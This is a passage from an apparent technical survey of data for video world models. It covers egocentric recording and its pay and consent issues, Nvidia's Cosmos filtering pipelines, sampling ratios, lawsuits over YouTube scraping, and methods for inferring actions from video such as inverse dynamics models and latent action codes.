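HubEgo's 15,548 environments are closer to a count of real places, but not an exact one. Amirian and colleagues define an environment as one contributor's setting of one type, such as that person's kitchen. Two colleagues in the same workshop count as two environments, while a plumber who works in ten clients' homes could count as one. Mecka's 1,106 scenes are categories, so thousands of different kitchens could share one entry. Under HubEgo's definition, Mecka's 14,019 participants would account for at least that many environments. The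 table makes HubEgo look 14 times as varied as Mecka, but the two may well be similar.

A count also ignores how evenly the footage is spread. To measure this, Amirian and colleagues calculate an effective number:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = e^{H}, \qquad H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of hours from contributor $i$. If everyone recorded the same amount, $N_{\text{eff}}$ would equal the number of contributors, and it falls as a few people come to dominate. HubEgo's 12,227 contributors have an effective number of 5,666, and its 56 task types an effective number of 31. Dong and colleagues report that the top 1% of Mecka's participants, about 140 people, supplied 17% of the clips. The median participant supplied 19 clips and the most prolific supplied 5,019.

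None of these measures shows whether two clips contain different physical events. Recordings of a hundred people wiping a hundred tables raise every count but may add little information about how objects behave. Li Zhongyu, a roboticist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that the same video repeated 100,000 times may add up to 100,000 hours but contains hardly any more information.

### Who records the footage, and what it costs

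Many of the people who record egocentric video do so during their ordinary jobs. 易 describes a Chinese garment factory whose management gave workers a headlamp-like camera and paid them an extra 10 yuan for each hour they wore it. HubEgo's contributors filmed their own trades with phones strapped to their heads. Objectways also stages scenes in a space furnished as a three-bedroom home, where NPR watched a woman record herself chopping onions. Other employees there wear head cameras while they unscrew bottle tops about 100 times with hand-held robot claws. This produces footage of a gripper without the expense of a robot.

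Crowdsourcing apps recruit people to film at home. Mifeng, a Chinese company that the robot maker AgiBot incubated, pays a base rate of 20 yuan per accepted hour, rising to 45 yuan for those who record the most in a day. When one contributor, 易, filmed about 30 minutes of chores, the platform accepted a little over 20 minutes and paid less than 10 yuan. Contributors also rent the camera, for 19 yuan a day during a promotion and about 39 yuan otherwise. At the base rate, a contributor needs almost two accepted hours a day to cover the full rent.

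Footage made without a robot sells for about 100 to 300 yuan an hour, according to 易, compared with 500 to 1,000 yuan for teleoperated robot data. At those prices, a collection the size of DreamDojo-HV would cost 4.4 to 13 million yuan, and the same number of hours of robot data would cost 22 to 44 million. The difference illustrates why developers start with human video, though Nvidia may have paid very different prices.

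Checking, labelling and converting raw footage adds to its cost. EconoTimes' *Robot Data Vendors Face High Processing Costs and Resale Limits* relays one unnamed expert's estimate, obtained by the newsletter ChinaTalk, that an hour of footage costs about 100 yuan to capture and 500 to 700 yuan to prepare for robot training. This second-hand estimate exceeds the sale prices that 易 found, so it probably refers to data with precise hand motion or other custom labels. If it is roughly right, well-labelled human video can cost as much as robot data.

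Companies are now collecting far more than the published datasets contain. Memories.ai told Shao that its network recorded over a million hours in its first month of beta testing, and that it aims for 10 million by March 2027. The retailer JD.com plans to gather 10 million hours in two years with the help of up to 600,000 people. These are the companies' own figures and targets, and the usable amount will be smaller. 易 explains that the number of hours people record, the number a platform approves and the number a buyer accepts often differ.

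### Consent

Some people who record first-person video for robot training do not know what it is for. At a textile factory in Karur, in southern India, NPR met Shoba Kirubakaran, who earns $90 a month and was wearing a GoPro for the third time on her employer's instructions. She learned from the reporter that the footage was for training robots. In Bengaluru, the staffing company Instawork offered to pay market vendors to wear iPhones on headbands. According to Kava (2026), in *Bengaluru market vendors hired to train AI robots that could replace them*, its representatives explained the purpose, but workers said they had only a spoken agreement. One shopkeeper had worn the camera for five days and been paid for two.

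HubEgo's contributors all agreed that developers could use their recordings to train and evaluate AI and robots. Hub Labs, the company behind the dataset, collected the recordings without the ethics review that a university study involving human subjects would normally need.

Getting consent from bystanders is harder. The Bengaluru shopkeeper's camera recorded customers paying, and Shao notes that gig workers' recordings can include colleagues and passers-by. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers such footage if the people in it are identifiable. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, confirmed this for camera glasses in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (October 2026). The statement lists an exception for purely personal or household use, which would be difficult to claim for footage recorded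 for sale. Camera glasses are also harder to notice than a phone strapped to the forehead, and the statement warns that people may not realise they are being filmed because the glasses look like ordinary eyewear.

The European rules may soon loosen. EU member states support amendments to the GDPR that would explicitly recognise "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for training AI and remove people's unconditional right to object. Soares (2026) reports in *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage* that these changes could make it easier for companies to train models on smart glasses recordings.

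Hub Labs removes footage of bystanders after recording. Its software checks one frame every 2 to 6 seconds for children, other people's faces and private text such as documents or number plates. It cuts every frame where it detects a child, along with 5 seconds on either side. For faces and text, it makes the same cut when two or more consecutive samples contain them, and withholds the whole segment when only one does. The company also removes sound, location data and footage of care work performed on another person. This is more protection than the Indian vendors' customers are known to have received, but the software could miss a face that appears for one second between two samples.

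Deleting bystanders also changes what a world model can learn. HubEgo's category for human interaction and handing things over contains 0.1 hours of footage, about six minutes of the dataset's 10,124 hours. Contributors who work alone probably account for some of this shortage. But a robot in a home or shop will often meet people who react to what it does, and a model trained on HubEgo would have almost no examples of that.

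## Web video, and how sources are filtered, mixed and licensed

General web video fills many of the gaps that games and worn cameras leave. It shows crowds, storms, traffic, animals and people reacting to one another, in many kinds of light. A network trained on enough of it learns how surfaces shift as a camera moves past them, how shadows follow objects, and how cloth, smoke and bodies usually move, but not what a command does. Nvidia explains in *Cosmos 3* (2026), the report on the third generation of its base video models, that a model trained on video alone learns to continue the most likely motion.

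Learning appearance and motion from web video takes enormous amounts of footage and computing, but after one developer has trained a model, many others can reuse it. *Wonder* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a camera-controlled world model from Adobe, calls open video generators such as Wan and HunyuanVideo the "de facto pretrained foundations" for later work.

Adapting a model can take far less data than pretraining it. *Physis-Lang* (2026) fine-tuned the Nano version of Cosmos 3 on about 183,000 captioned videos, roughly one for every 1,900 clips in Nvidia's pretraining set. *CosmosAlign* (2026) taught the same model to forecast traffic video from five frames by training a small set of added weights, first on two traffic datasets and then only on the one relevant to the task. Both projects control the video with text and starting frames rather than actions. A developer who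 later adds actions would still be using a model pretrained on data that someone else chose.

### The Cosmos corpora

Nvidia has described its corpora in some detail. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) introduced the first Cosmos models, and *World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) introduced their successor, Cosmos-Predict2.5.

| Models | Raw footage | Clips kept | Share of clips that passed the filters |
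|---|---|---|---|
| First Cosmos models (January 2025) | 20 million hours | About 100 million | About 30% |
| Cosmos-Predict2.5 (November 2025) | 35 million hours, from over 200 million videos | About 200 million | About 4% |
| Cosmos 3 (June 2026) | 3 billion videos | 347.7 million | – |

The clips for Cosmos-Predict2.5 last 5 to 60 seconds, so 200 million of them total between about 280,000 and 3.3 million hours. Even the lower figure is six times the length of DreamDojo-HV.

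Nvidia attributes the higher quality of the Cosmos-Predict2.5 data to much stricter filtering. The new model also improved on the old one, but Nvidia changed the architecture, text encoder and training method at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the filters. The Genie team's test changed only the filtering, so it is more direct evidence, though at a far smaller scale.

The Cosmos-Predict2.5 pipeline also excluded video games, animation and cartoons because they show physically unrealistic events. This suits a model meant to simulate robots and cars, but a developer who wants to build a playable fantasy world on it has to add such footage later.

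### From raw video to training clip

The first step is to split videos into shots. An edited video jumps from one place to another, and a model trained across the cut would learn that a scene can change completely between two frames. For Cosmos 3, Nvidia finds the cuts with a network called TransNetV2. Nvidia then crops black borders and converts every clip to a standard format. The Cosmos-Predict2.5 pipeline also discarded clips shorter than 5 seconds.

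Quality filters come next, with those that need less compute running earlier. For Cosmos-Predict2.5, Nvidia scored each clip's visual appeal, measured its motion, and checked for excessive on-screen text. Further filters caught compression damage and editing effects, such as one video playing inside another. A vision-language model checked only the clips that passed the other filters, because it needs the most compute. For Cosmos 3, Nvidia describes each clip's defects with about 100 yes-or-no tags. It rejects split-screen, rotated and static videos, but keeps clips with text overlays or motion blur for pretraining.

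Some of these filters remove footage that an interactive model needs. A static clip, for example, resembles what a user sees when standing still in a quiet room. Developers therefore put some inactivity back later. Nvidia keeps idle stretches in Cosmos 3's action-labelled data and records their length to control how often they appear in training. Filters for visual appeal probably also favour well-lit, well-framed shots over the cluttered views a warehouse robot gets. For the specialised robot, driving and factory footage in Cosmos-Predict2.5, Nvidia dropped the vision-language filter and adjusted the others. It also sped up recordings of very slow robots, which makes the pace more consistent but misrepresents how fast those robots move.

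Removing duplicates is mainly a problem of scale. An embedding network converts each clip into a list of numbers, so that similar clips get similar lists. Comparing 400 million clips with one another would take about $8 \times 10^{16}$ comparisons. Nvidia instead sorts clips into 20,000 clusters and compares them only within each cluster. If 400 million clips were spread evenly, the number of comparisons would fall to

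$$20{,}000 \times \frac{20{,}000^2}{2} = 4 \times 10^{12}$$

which is 20,000 times fewer. The Cosmos-Predict2.5 pipeline keeps the version with the highest resolution. Deduplication has a possible cost for interactive models, because two clips that start in the same corridor and turn in opposite directions may have very similar embeddings. Such a pair is unusually good evidence of what turning does, and the pipeline might delete half of it.

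Camera motion is the easiest action to recover from ordinary video, because it changes the whole picture. Software estimates where the camera was at each moment by comparing frames. Nvidia used two such programs on its web clips and discarded results with heavy jitter or implausible lens settings. This left 1.9 million clips (about 4,600 hours), equivalent to around 0.5% of the number of clips in the pretraining set. Xu and colleagues smooth the estimated camera path and convert it into a sequence of discrete actions.

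A vision-language model then writes the captions. For Cosmos-Predict2.5, it wrote captions of three lengths for each 5-second window. Nvidia found that free-form captions were accurate but left out details of complex scenes, so Cosmos 3's captioning model fills in a form with fields for subjects, background, lighting, camera work and changes over time. On Nvidia's own benchmark, these structured captions covered more of what was visible and remained accurate.

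Finally, developers sort the clips by category so that they can choose how much of each to use. Nvidia used 26 categories for Cosmos-Predict2.5 and 47 for Cosmos 3. But the web lacks some kinds of footage. Nvidia found that even the Cosmos 3 corpus contained too little footage of robots, driving and warehouses, and that the model often struggled with physical interactions in those settings. To help, Nvidia made five synthetic datasets covering robots, traffic, people, warehouse work, and physical effects such as collisions and fluids.

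### Two mixtures from one developer

Robbyant, the robotics company of China's Ant Group, has published two open interactive world models, and the data sections of the papers explain what each source is for. *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026) introduced LingBot-World in January. *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) described version 2.0 in July.

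| Source | What it supplies in LingBot-World | What it supplies in LingBot-World 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| General or web video | Many places and ways of moving through them, from the viewpoints of people, animals and vehicles | Wide coverage, including rare scenes |
| Robbyant's own egocentric video | Not a separate source | Real first-person interaction and natural handling of objects |
| Games | Frames paired with key presses and camera data | Exact timing of actions such as jumping, attacking, driving and flying |
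| Scenes rendered in Unreal Engine, a game engine | Exact camera positions on planned routes | Accurate geometry, grouped with the game data |

For the first model, Robbyant planned its game recordings to include behaviour that ordinary play lacks. Players wandered freely, walked in closed loops, circled landmarks, moved backward and stood still to watch a crowd. They also opened doors, picked things up and fought. This captures a wider range of actions than recording a skilled bot, as MIRA's developers did, but the play is less realistic.

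The Unreal Engine footage addresses a bias in real video, where the camera mostly moves forward and seldom returns to a place it has shown. Robbyant's software generated rectangular routes, full turns and looks back at earlier positions, which train the model to redraw a place consistently. It also imported paths recorded on handheld devices, including their shake. Xu and colleagues rendered synthetic scenes for similar reasons and also played some clips in reverse, so that a walk forward became a walk backward. Reversal works well in an empty street, but it would create physically impossible motion in a clip of someone pouring a drink.

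LingBot-World's captions also separate the scene from the movement. Each clip has one caption describing everything, one describing only the static surroundings, and a series of timed descriptions of events. The static caption matters because if the text always mentioned a left turn, the network could infer the movement from the text and learn little from the control signal.

Version 2.0 relies on captions even more. It accepts only camera positions and text prompts, so a command to attack reaches the model as text. During data preparation, the game's input log helps the captioning system find when a short action began and ended, and the caption for that chunk of video then describes the action. The team also removes any wording that reveals later events. This design lets web video and game footage train the same controls, since a caption can describe a sword stroke in either. However, text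 makes the controls less precise, because "swings a sword" specifies much less than a timed series of button presses.

LingBot-World 2.0 offers a wider range of actions than its predecessor. The training method also changed, and neither data section lists hours or proportions, so it is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the footage.

### Sampling ratios

Developers choose how often to draw from each source, so a dataset's size doesn't determine how much it influences a model. After pretraining, Cosmos 3 goes through a second training stage with a different mixture of video. Strictly filtered clips from the pretraining set make up 46.0% of this mixture, and clips of robots, driving, human activity and egocentric work make up 43.9%. The remaining 10.1% shows things that are difficult for the model, such as fast or intricate motion.

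A worked example shows how strong the effect can be. Gao and colleagues trained DreamDojo on human video from three collections introduced earlier: 55 hours recorded with motion-tracking gloves, 829 hours from EgoDex, and 43,827 hours from DreamDojo-HV. Suppose a developer draws from them at a ratio of 1:2:10. If $w_i$ is the weight of collection $i$, $h_i$ its length in hours, and $N$ the total hours of footage the model processes in training, then the number of times the model sees each hour of that collection is

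$$n_i = \frac{N}{h_i} \cdot \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The total $N$ and the sum of the weights cancel when comparing two collections. For the smallest and the largest, the result is

$$\frac{n_{\text{gloves}}}{n_{\text{HV}}} = \frac{1/55}{10/43{,}827} \approx 80$$

| Collection | Hours | Share if drawn by size | Share at 1:2:10 | Times seen for each pass through DreamDojo-HV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
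| Glove recordings | 55 | 0.12% | 7.7% | 80 |
| EgoDex | 829 | 1.9% | 15.4% | 10.6 |
| DreamDojo-HV | 43,827 | 98.0% | 76.9% | 1 |

An hour of glove footage appears in training 80 times as often as an hour of DreamDojo-HV, even though the ratio appears to favour the largest collection. The precise hand poses may make this worthwhile, but with that much repetition the model may start to memorise the tables and lighting of the one laboratory in the footage. An advertised total of 44,711 hours can be accurate without showing that almost a quarter of the footage sampled in training comes from 884 of those hours.

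Sampling sources in proportion to their size also has problems. Cosmos 3's action-labelled data contains 61,300 hours, of which 41,300 are egocentric video, 10,000 are driving, 5,400 are robot recordings and 4,600 are the web clips with estimated camera paths. AgiBot machines account for over 80% of the robot hours, so the training mixture would include little data from any other robot. The best ratio depends on what the model is for, and finding it takes experiments that vary only the mixture.

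### Who may use the footage

Nvidia describes the sources for Cosmos-Predict2.5 as proprietary datasets and open internet platforms. Copying a publicly available video may not be allowed. YouTube's terms of service, for instance, forbid automated scraping without permission, and most creators keep the copyright in what they upload.

Video creators have sued Nvidia over Cosmos at least twice. *Nvidia Sued for Scraping YouTube After 404 Media Investigation* (Cole, August 2024) reported that the YouTube creator David Millette had accused the company of unjust enrichment and unfair competition. Millette later dropped the case, according to *Ted Entertainment v. NVIDIA COMPLAINT. NVIDIA sued for alleged infringement in videos* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025).

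The owners of h3h3 Productions and two golf channels filed the second suit in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Faces Class Action Over Scraping YouTube to Train AI* (2025) reports that they allege Nvidia bypassed YouTube's protective measures to take millions of videos. They are suing under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that prohibits bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted works. This shifts the dispute from whether training on the videos is fair use to how Nvidia obtained them.

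Nvidia argues that the law covers locks on access but not locks on copying, and that the complaint identifies no lock on access, according to the summary in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *NVIDIA moves to dismiss YouTube creator Ted Entertainment’s complaint* (2026). The distinction matters because anyone can watch a public YouTube video without a password. Miller (2026) reported in *US judge questions if Nvidia AI training lawsuit is copyright dispute* that in July 2026 the judge questioned whether the case was really a copyright dispute. The judge had not ruled by then.

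Other judges have been more receptive to similar claims. In August, Davis reported in *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* that a case against Snap could proceed. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that in October a judge allowed a case against TikTok's owner, finding it plausible that the company had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections. A suit against Apple was also allowed to proceed that month, according to MediaPost's *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026). Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* reports the same outcome for the video-generation company Runway in New York.

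These rulings establish that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation, but they do not decide whether the companies broke the law. It is also unclear how a defeat for Nvidia would affect the interactive models other developers have already built on Cosmos.

A game's publisher normally holds the copyright in the art, characters and music on screen, so a player who agrees to share a recording can't license the game it shows. One solution is to work with the publisher, as MIRA's developers did with Epic Games. Another is to avoid commercial games. Robbyant built its Unreal Engine scenes from licensed assets and its own environments.

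Published datasets have their own conditions. The Rocket League release, for example, excludes commercial use. Nvidia has released Cosmos 3's code, trained weights and synthetic datasets under the Linux Foundation's OpenMDW-1.1 licence, but not the web clips. Other developers can therefore build on the model but cannot inspect most of the video used to train it.

Legal uncertainty makes footage with clear permissions and recorded inputs more valuable. General Intuition, which has access to Medal's clips, raised money in 2026 at a $6.2 billion valuation, although this also reflects its models, staff and prospects.

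## Recovering the actions that video does not record

To train on footage that lacks recorded inputs, developers must infer each person's actions from the images. Some methods recover explicit labels, such as key presses or body poses, which a person can read and check. Others infer latent actions, which need no labels but can contain the wrong information.

### Inverse dynamics models

An inverse dynamics model infers an action from the frames before and after it. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022), Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI used one to train a Minecraft agent on public videos. They paid contractors to play while software logged their inputs, and trained the inverse dynamics model on 1,962 hours of these recordings. They then used it to label the actions in about 70,000 hours of web video, filtered from 270,000 hours.

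Training maximises the probability of each recorded action given a whole clip of $T$ frames:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{t} \log p_\theta(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T)$$

The clip includes frames after time $t$, so an inverse dynamics model can infer the action from its visible effect. If a block of dirt cracks and disappears, the player was almost certainly holding the attack button. This task is much easier than playing the game, which requires choosing each action from the past alone, so a network that imitates players has to infer their intentions. Baker and colleagues found that the inverse dynamics model needed about a hundredth as much data as an imitating agent trained on the same recordings.

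On contractors' recordings kept out of training, the model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly and explained 97% of the variation in mouse movement. Its accuracy on web video is unknown and may well be lower. When the team trained an agent on the labelled web video, the agent's error on the contractors' recordings began to rise after seven passes through the data, even as its error on web video kept falling. Baker and colleagues suggest that contractors play differently, or that web videos look different. Either difference could also cause the model to mislabel web video.

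VPT produced an agent that, after further training by trial and error, could craft diamond tools, which takes a skilled human more than 20 minutes. The labels for a world model must also include commands that do nothing, such as pressing jump in mid-air, so that the model can learn when a command has no effect. No inverse dynamics model can recover a key press that leaves no trace in the video, so inferred labels may include too few of these commands.

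### One labelling model for many games

VPT's labelling model works only for Minecraft, but *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) trained a general one. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play across 31 games in a month, and the team used recordings of this kind to train a 1-billion-parameter vision-language model to output keyboard and mouse events. Each event has its own timestamp, so the model outputs nothing for moments when the player does nothing.

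The team also measured how much the model depends on later frames. They shifted the video so that the model received frames from slightly after each action, and averaged the results over six games.

| How far ahead the model looks | Keyboard accuracy | Correlation with real horizontal mouse movement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 milliseconds | 39% | 0.11 |
| 50 milliseconds | 49% | 0.80 |
| 100 milliseconds | 73% | 0.80 |
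| 150 milliseconds | 77% | 0.89 |
| 200 milliseconds | 74% | 0.89 |

Without later frames, the model's estimates of mouse movement are almost useless. The model needs to see further ahead to identify key presses accurately, probably because moving the mouse turns the view at once, while pressing a key often starts an animation that takes a moment to become visible.

On those six games, all of which were in its training data, the general model identified key presses more accurately than separate models trained for each game. Its accuracy ranged from 61% in Minecraft to 86% in Brotato, a 2D shooter. Choi and colleagues then tested the model on two games outside that data.

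| Model | Keyboard accuracy, *Battlefield 6* | Keyboard accuracy, *Ogu and the Secret Forest* |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist trained on the game | 62% | 12% |
| General model, no examples | 48% | 28% |
| General model, given a short labelled sample as input | 53% | 28% |
| General model, fine-tuned on the game | 59% | 27% |

The general model identified the direction of mouse movement in *Battlefield 6* about as well as the specialist did, but its estimates of the size of each movement were off by a factor of more than three because it had no information about the player's mouse sensitivity. A short labelled sample reduced that error to 7% or less. The keyboard results were weaker; in *Ogu*, the general model more than doubled the specialist's score but still got most key presses wrong. A developer who wants precise labels for a new game will probably still need some recorded play from it.

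Choi and colleagues used the general model to label 1,055 hours of YouTube gameplay, then pretrained a robot controller on that footage and the human recordings. Compared with pretraining on the human recordings alone, adding the imperfectly labelled footage raised success at simulated navigation from 75.3% to 83.3% but lowered success on a simulated object-handling benchmark from 96.6% to 92.2%. The team thinks this is because handling objects depends more on precise labels. If so, inferred labels may teach a world model roughly what a command does but make it less accurate about the exact effect.

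### Inputs shown on screen

Some people who upload gameplay add a small picture of a controller whose buttons light up when pressed. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) used these overlays in *NitroGen* to recover real inputs from public video. They collected 71,000 hours from 818 creators, covering more than 1,000 games.

Their software finds the controller by comparing 25 frames from each video with about 300 controller templates. A second network then takes pairs of consecutive frames, places each joystick on an 11-by-11 grid, and classifies each button as pressed or not. The team trained this network on 8 million synthetic frames, which they made by pasting controllers with random inputs onto game footage. They varied the controllers' size and transparency, and the video compression, to imitate real uploads.

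The software that reads input overlays was tested on recordings from six games for which the true inputs were known. Its button accuracy averaged 96%, and it explained 84% of the variation in joystick position. The 96% figure is less impressive if most buttons are up most of the time, since a network that never detected a press would also score well. Some errors also arise before the software reads the overlay, because overlays lag slightly behind the player and players can remap their buttons, so the same press can mean different things in two videos of one game.

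Unlike an inverse dynamics model, this method can capture button presses that had no visible effect. But it works only for videos with an overlay, so the data favours action games played with a controller. Fifteen games supply more than 1,000 hours each, so together they account for well over a third of the final dataset.

NitroGen trains a network to play games. The network takes in one frame and outputs the next 16 actions, but it doesn't predict future frames as a world model would. Because they were training a player, Magne and colleagues kept only chunks of footage in which at least half the moments contain an input, which left 40,000 hours. A world model also needs idle stretches, so anyone training one on the released dataset should probably restore some of the discarded footage. The team also hides the controller overlay in the training frames. A world model's developer would need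 to do the same, or the model would learn to draw controllers.

### Body poses from third-person video

Most real-world footage has no controller inputs, so an explicit action label has to describe the movement itself. Nvidia and Adobe estimate camera movement for web clips. Body movement is harder to recover from egocentric video, because a head-mounted camera shows little of the wearer. A camera across the room shows the whole body, but not from the first-person viewpoint.

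*EgoExo-WM*, by Tran, Martín-Martín and Grauman, combines third-person and first-person views. It estimates a person's 3D pose from third-person video and uses the change in pose as the action. Each action has 69 numbers: three for the movement of the body through space and three angles for each of 22 joints. To convert the video to a first-person view, software reconstructs the scene in 3D, renders it from the person's viewpoint and draws a skeleton of the hands at their estimated positions. A video generator then turns this rough rendering into a finished clip.

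The conversion is slow, so the team converted only about ten hours of instructional and everyday video. To test whether the converted video helped, they compared three world models, each trained on 200 hours of video. One was trained only on Nymeria, a first-person dataset whose participants wore motion-capture suits. For the other two, the team replaced ten of those hours with third-person video, raw for one model and converted for the other. The table gives each model's average error in predicting image features over two seconds, followed by the share of wrist positions it predicted closely.

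| Training footage | HOMAGE (household tasks) | LEMMA (household tasks) | Ego-Exo4D, bike | Ego-Exo4D, cooking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours of Nymeria | 0.058; 40% | 0.055; 53% | 0.042; 56% | 0.053; 46% |
| 190 hours, plus 10 raw | 0.053; 45% | 0.049; 56% | 0.040; 53% | 0.052; 44% |
| 190 hours, plus 10 converted | 0.047; 53% | 0.045; 62% | 0.040; 60% | 0.052; 52% |

Replacing 5% of the footage with converted video cut the error on both sets of household tasks by almost a fifth. The raw video shows the same activities, so comparing it with the converted video separates the benefit of conversion from the benefit of variety. Conversion and variety both helped with household tasks. On the two Ego-Exo4D sets, conversion improved only the wrist positions, and raw video made those slightly worse. Tran and colleagues suggest that the improvement was limited because Nymeria already covers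 cooking well and their ten hours of video contained little relevant to bikes.

They also used the world models to pick, from four candidate movements, the one whose predicted outcome was closest to a goal image. The converted footage reduced the error in the chosen body positions by 4% to 8%, which is a modest gain, though large for ten hours of video.

The method is less suited to fine handwork because the action contains no finger movements, so the video generator has to fill in what happens where a hand meets an object. Tran and colleagues report trouble with hidden hands, precise contact and small objects. A world model trained on such clips learns the generated contact as if it had been observed.

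### Learning actions without labels

Latent action methods avoid choosing a format for the action. Suppose that the next frame depends on the current frame $o_t$, the agent's action $a_t$, and everything else that changes unpredictably, $n_t$:

$$o_{t+1} = f(o_t, a_t, n_t)$$

A network that receives only $o_t$ can predict the parts of the picture that stay the same or move predictably. Its remaining error comes from $a_t$ and $n_t$. Now add an encoder $E$ that receives both frames and outputs a small code $z_t$, and a decoder $D$ that must rebuild the second frame from the first frame and the code. Training minimises

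$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert o_{t+1} - D(o_t, z_t)\big\rVert^2 + \beta\,R(z_t), \qquad z_t = E(o_t, o_{t+1})$$

where $R$ is a penalty on the amount of information in the code and $\beta$ sets its strength. The decoder already has the first frame, so repeating its contents in the code is a waste of space. The code can reduce the error only by describing $a_t$ or $n_t$. If the agent causes most of the change in the footage, and the penalty leaves room for little else, the code should come to represent the action.

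After training, the encoder converts unlabelled video into sequences of codes, which the world model takes as its action input. When the world model is in use, there is no next frame to encode, so either the user picks a code directly or a small network, trained on some labelled data, translates real commands into codes.

### How large the code should be

A toy example shows why the size of the code matters. A dark strip of 16 pixels has one lit pixel, which represents a gripper. At each step, the gripper moves one or four pixels left or right, with equal probability, and it stays away from the ends.

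Distinguishing four possible movements takes a two-bit code. With only one bit, the encoder can separate left from right, but small and large movements in the same direction get the same code. The decoder's best guess for their size is then the average, 2.5 pixels, which is always wrong by 1.5 pixels.

With four bits, the encoder can instead send the gripper's final position, which on this strip amounts to copying the whole next frame. The table shows the result of taking the code from a clip in which the gripper moved from pixel 8 to pixel 9 and applying it to a gripper at pixel 12, which should move to pixel 13.

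| Size of code | What the code can contain | Error in the original clip | Result in the new clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | Direction | 1.5 pixels | 14.5 |
| 2 bits | Exact movement | None | 13 |
| 4 bits | Final position | None | 9 |

The four-bit code is useless for control, but reconstruction error alone does not show this because it rebuilds the original clip as well as the two-bit code does. The failure appears only when someone reuses the four-bit code in another scene.

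The first Genie model used one of eight codes per frame, or three bits. This limit suited 2D platform games, which have few controls, and let a person play by choosing a number from 0 to 7. Bruce and colleagues compare finding out what each number does to learning the buttons on a new controller. Only the list of eight codes is kept for play, and the rest of the latent action model is discarded.

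Bruce and colleagues measured control by generating each clip twice, once with codes inferred from the real video and once with random codes, and calculating how much further the random version was from the real clip than the other. The gap was 1.91 decibels when the encoder received the original pixels and 1.33 when it received compressed frames, although the generated video looked slightly better with compressed frames. Compression had apparently removed some of the motion that the encoder needed.

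Genie also tested its action codes in CoinRun, a platform game that was almost certainly missing from the training videos. It trained an agent on expert play labelled with the codes, then used a small sample of real actions to map the codes to buttons. With 200 labelled examples, the agent solved as many levels as one trained directly on the expert's actions. The mapping did not use the current image, so each code must have had a fairly stable meaning throughout the game.

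Eight codes cannot describe the many ways a hand can turn a jar, so models for richer footage often use continuous codes, which are lists of numbers that vary smoothly. DreamDojo uses continuous codes and also compares its latent actions with measured ones. To limit how much a continuous code can carry, developers commonly make the encoder output a range of values, draw a random value from that range, and penalise ranges that differ from one fixed bell curve. A weak penalty lets the encoder send almost anything, but one that is too strong makes every code look like the same random noise, which carries no information.

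### Codes that absorb the background

Suppose a lamp beside the toy gripper flickers at random and lights eight other pixels. A wrong guess about the lamp spoils eight pixels and a wrong guess about the gripper spoils only two, so the training objective favours using the code to record the lamp. Real footage contains many similar changes unrelated to the action, such as traffic, moving leaves and camera shake.

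*Segment to Focus* (2026) documents this failure in simulated control tasks with a shaking camera, random colour changes and a video playing behind the agent. A standard latent action model reproduced all of these accurately, even though it could not have predicted them from earlier frames, so the information must have come through the code. The paper masks the background so that encoding it brings no benefit.

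In *Causally Debiased Latent Action Model for Embodied Action-Conditioned World Models*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in the encoder behind DreamDojo, a large robot model. When they shifted the image slightly, as a bumped camera would, the encoder produced a code about 0.55 times the size of an ordinary action's. Two clips from the same recording also tended to have similar codes even when the actions differed. After DreamDojo was adapted to robot commands, the arm in its predictions kept moving when the command was zero.

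Wei and colleagues retrained the encoder with three changes. The first counts errors on the body and the objects it handles more heavily than errors in the background. The second gives similar codes to clips with the same type of action, such as pouring or opening. The third requires two identical frames to produce a code near zero. The response to the image shift fell from 0.55 to 0.16. With robot commands as input, the retrained models' error in following actions was 35% lower at 2 billion parameters and 30% lower at 14 billion. However, grouping clips by type of action requires rough labels for some of the footage, which gives up part of the advantage of using unlabelled video. The other two changes still use clips without labels.

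Masking and reweighting work best when software can identify which part of the picture belongs to the agent. Other people in the video are harder to handle. If a colleague walks past while someone chops onions, the colleague's movement can't be predicted from the first frame either, so it can end up in the same code as the chopping. Part of that code then corresponds to nothing a robot can do, because the robot has no command that moves the colleague.

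Developers can also test directly for copying. *CLAW* (2026) applies codes from one scene to others and measures how much of the original scene carries over, using a code that contains the entire next frame as the worst case. A code that the world model ignores would also score low, even though it controls nothing, so the paper pairs this test with the measure of control used for Genie.

### Codes that change meaning between scenes

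Even a code that contains only the action can fail to transfer. Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Olaf-World*, prove that the training objective does not require "forward" to have the same code in a forest and in a city. Let $G_c$ be any reversible scrambling of the codes, with a different one for each scene $c$. Define a new encoder and decoder:

$$E'(o_t, o_{t+1}) = G_c\big(E(o_t, o_{t+1})\big), \qquad D'(o_t, z) = D\big(o_t, G_c^{-1}(z)\big)$$

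The new encoder scrambles each code differently depending on the scene, and the new decoder, which can recognise the scene from the first frame, unscrambles it. The predictions and their error stay the same. But if a code from the forest is used in the city, the decoder will apply the city's unscrambling and get the wrong code. The bell-curve penalty rules out most scramblings, but the encoder can still reorder the numbers in a code or flip their signs differently in each scene.

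The proof shows only that the objective allows this failure. Genie's codes stayed fairly consistent without any special measure, perhaps because one network handles every scene and similar movements tend to receive similar codes. Jiang and colleagues found a partial failure in AdaWorld, an earlier system with continuous codes, after retraining it on the same footage as their own model. They trained a simple classifier to recognise eight movement and camera commands from the codes of first-person game clips. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.60 on other first-person clips and 0.48 on third-person ones.

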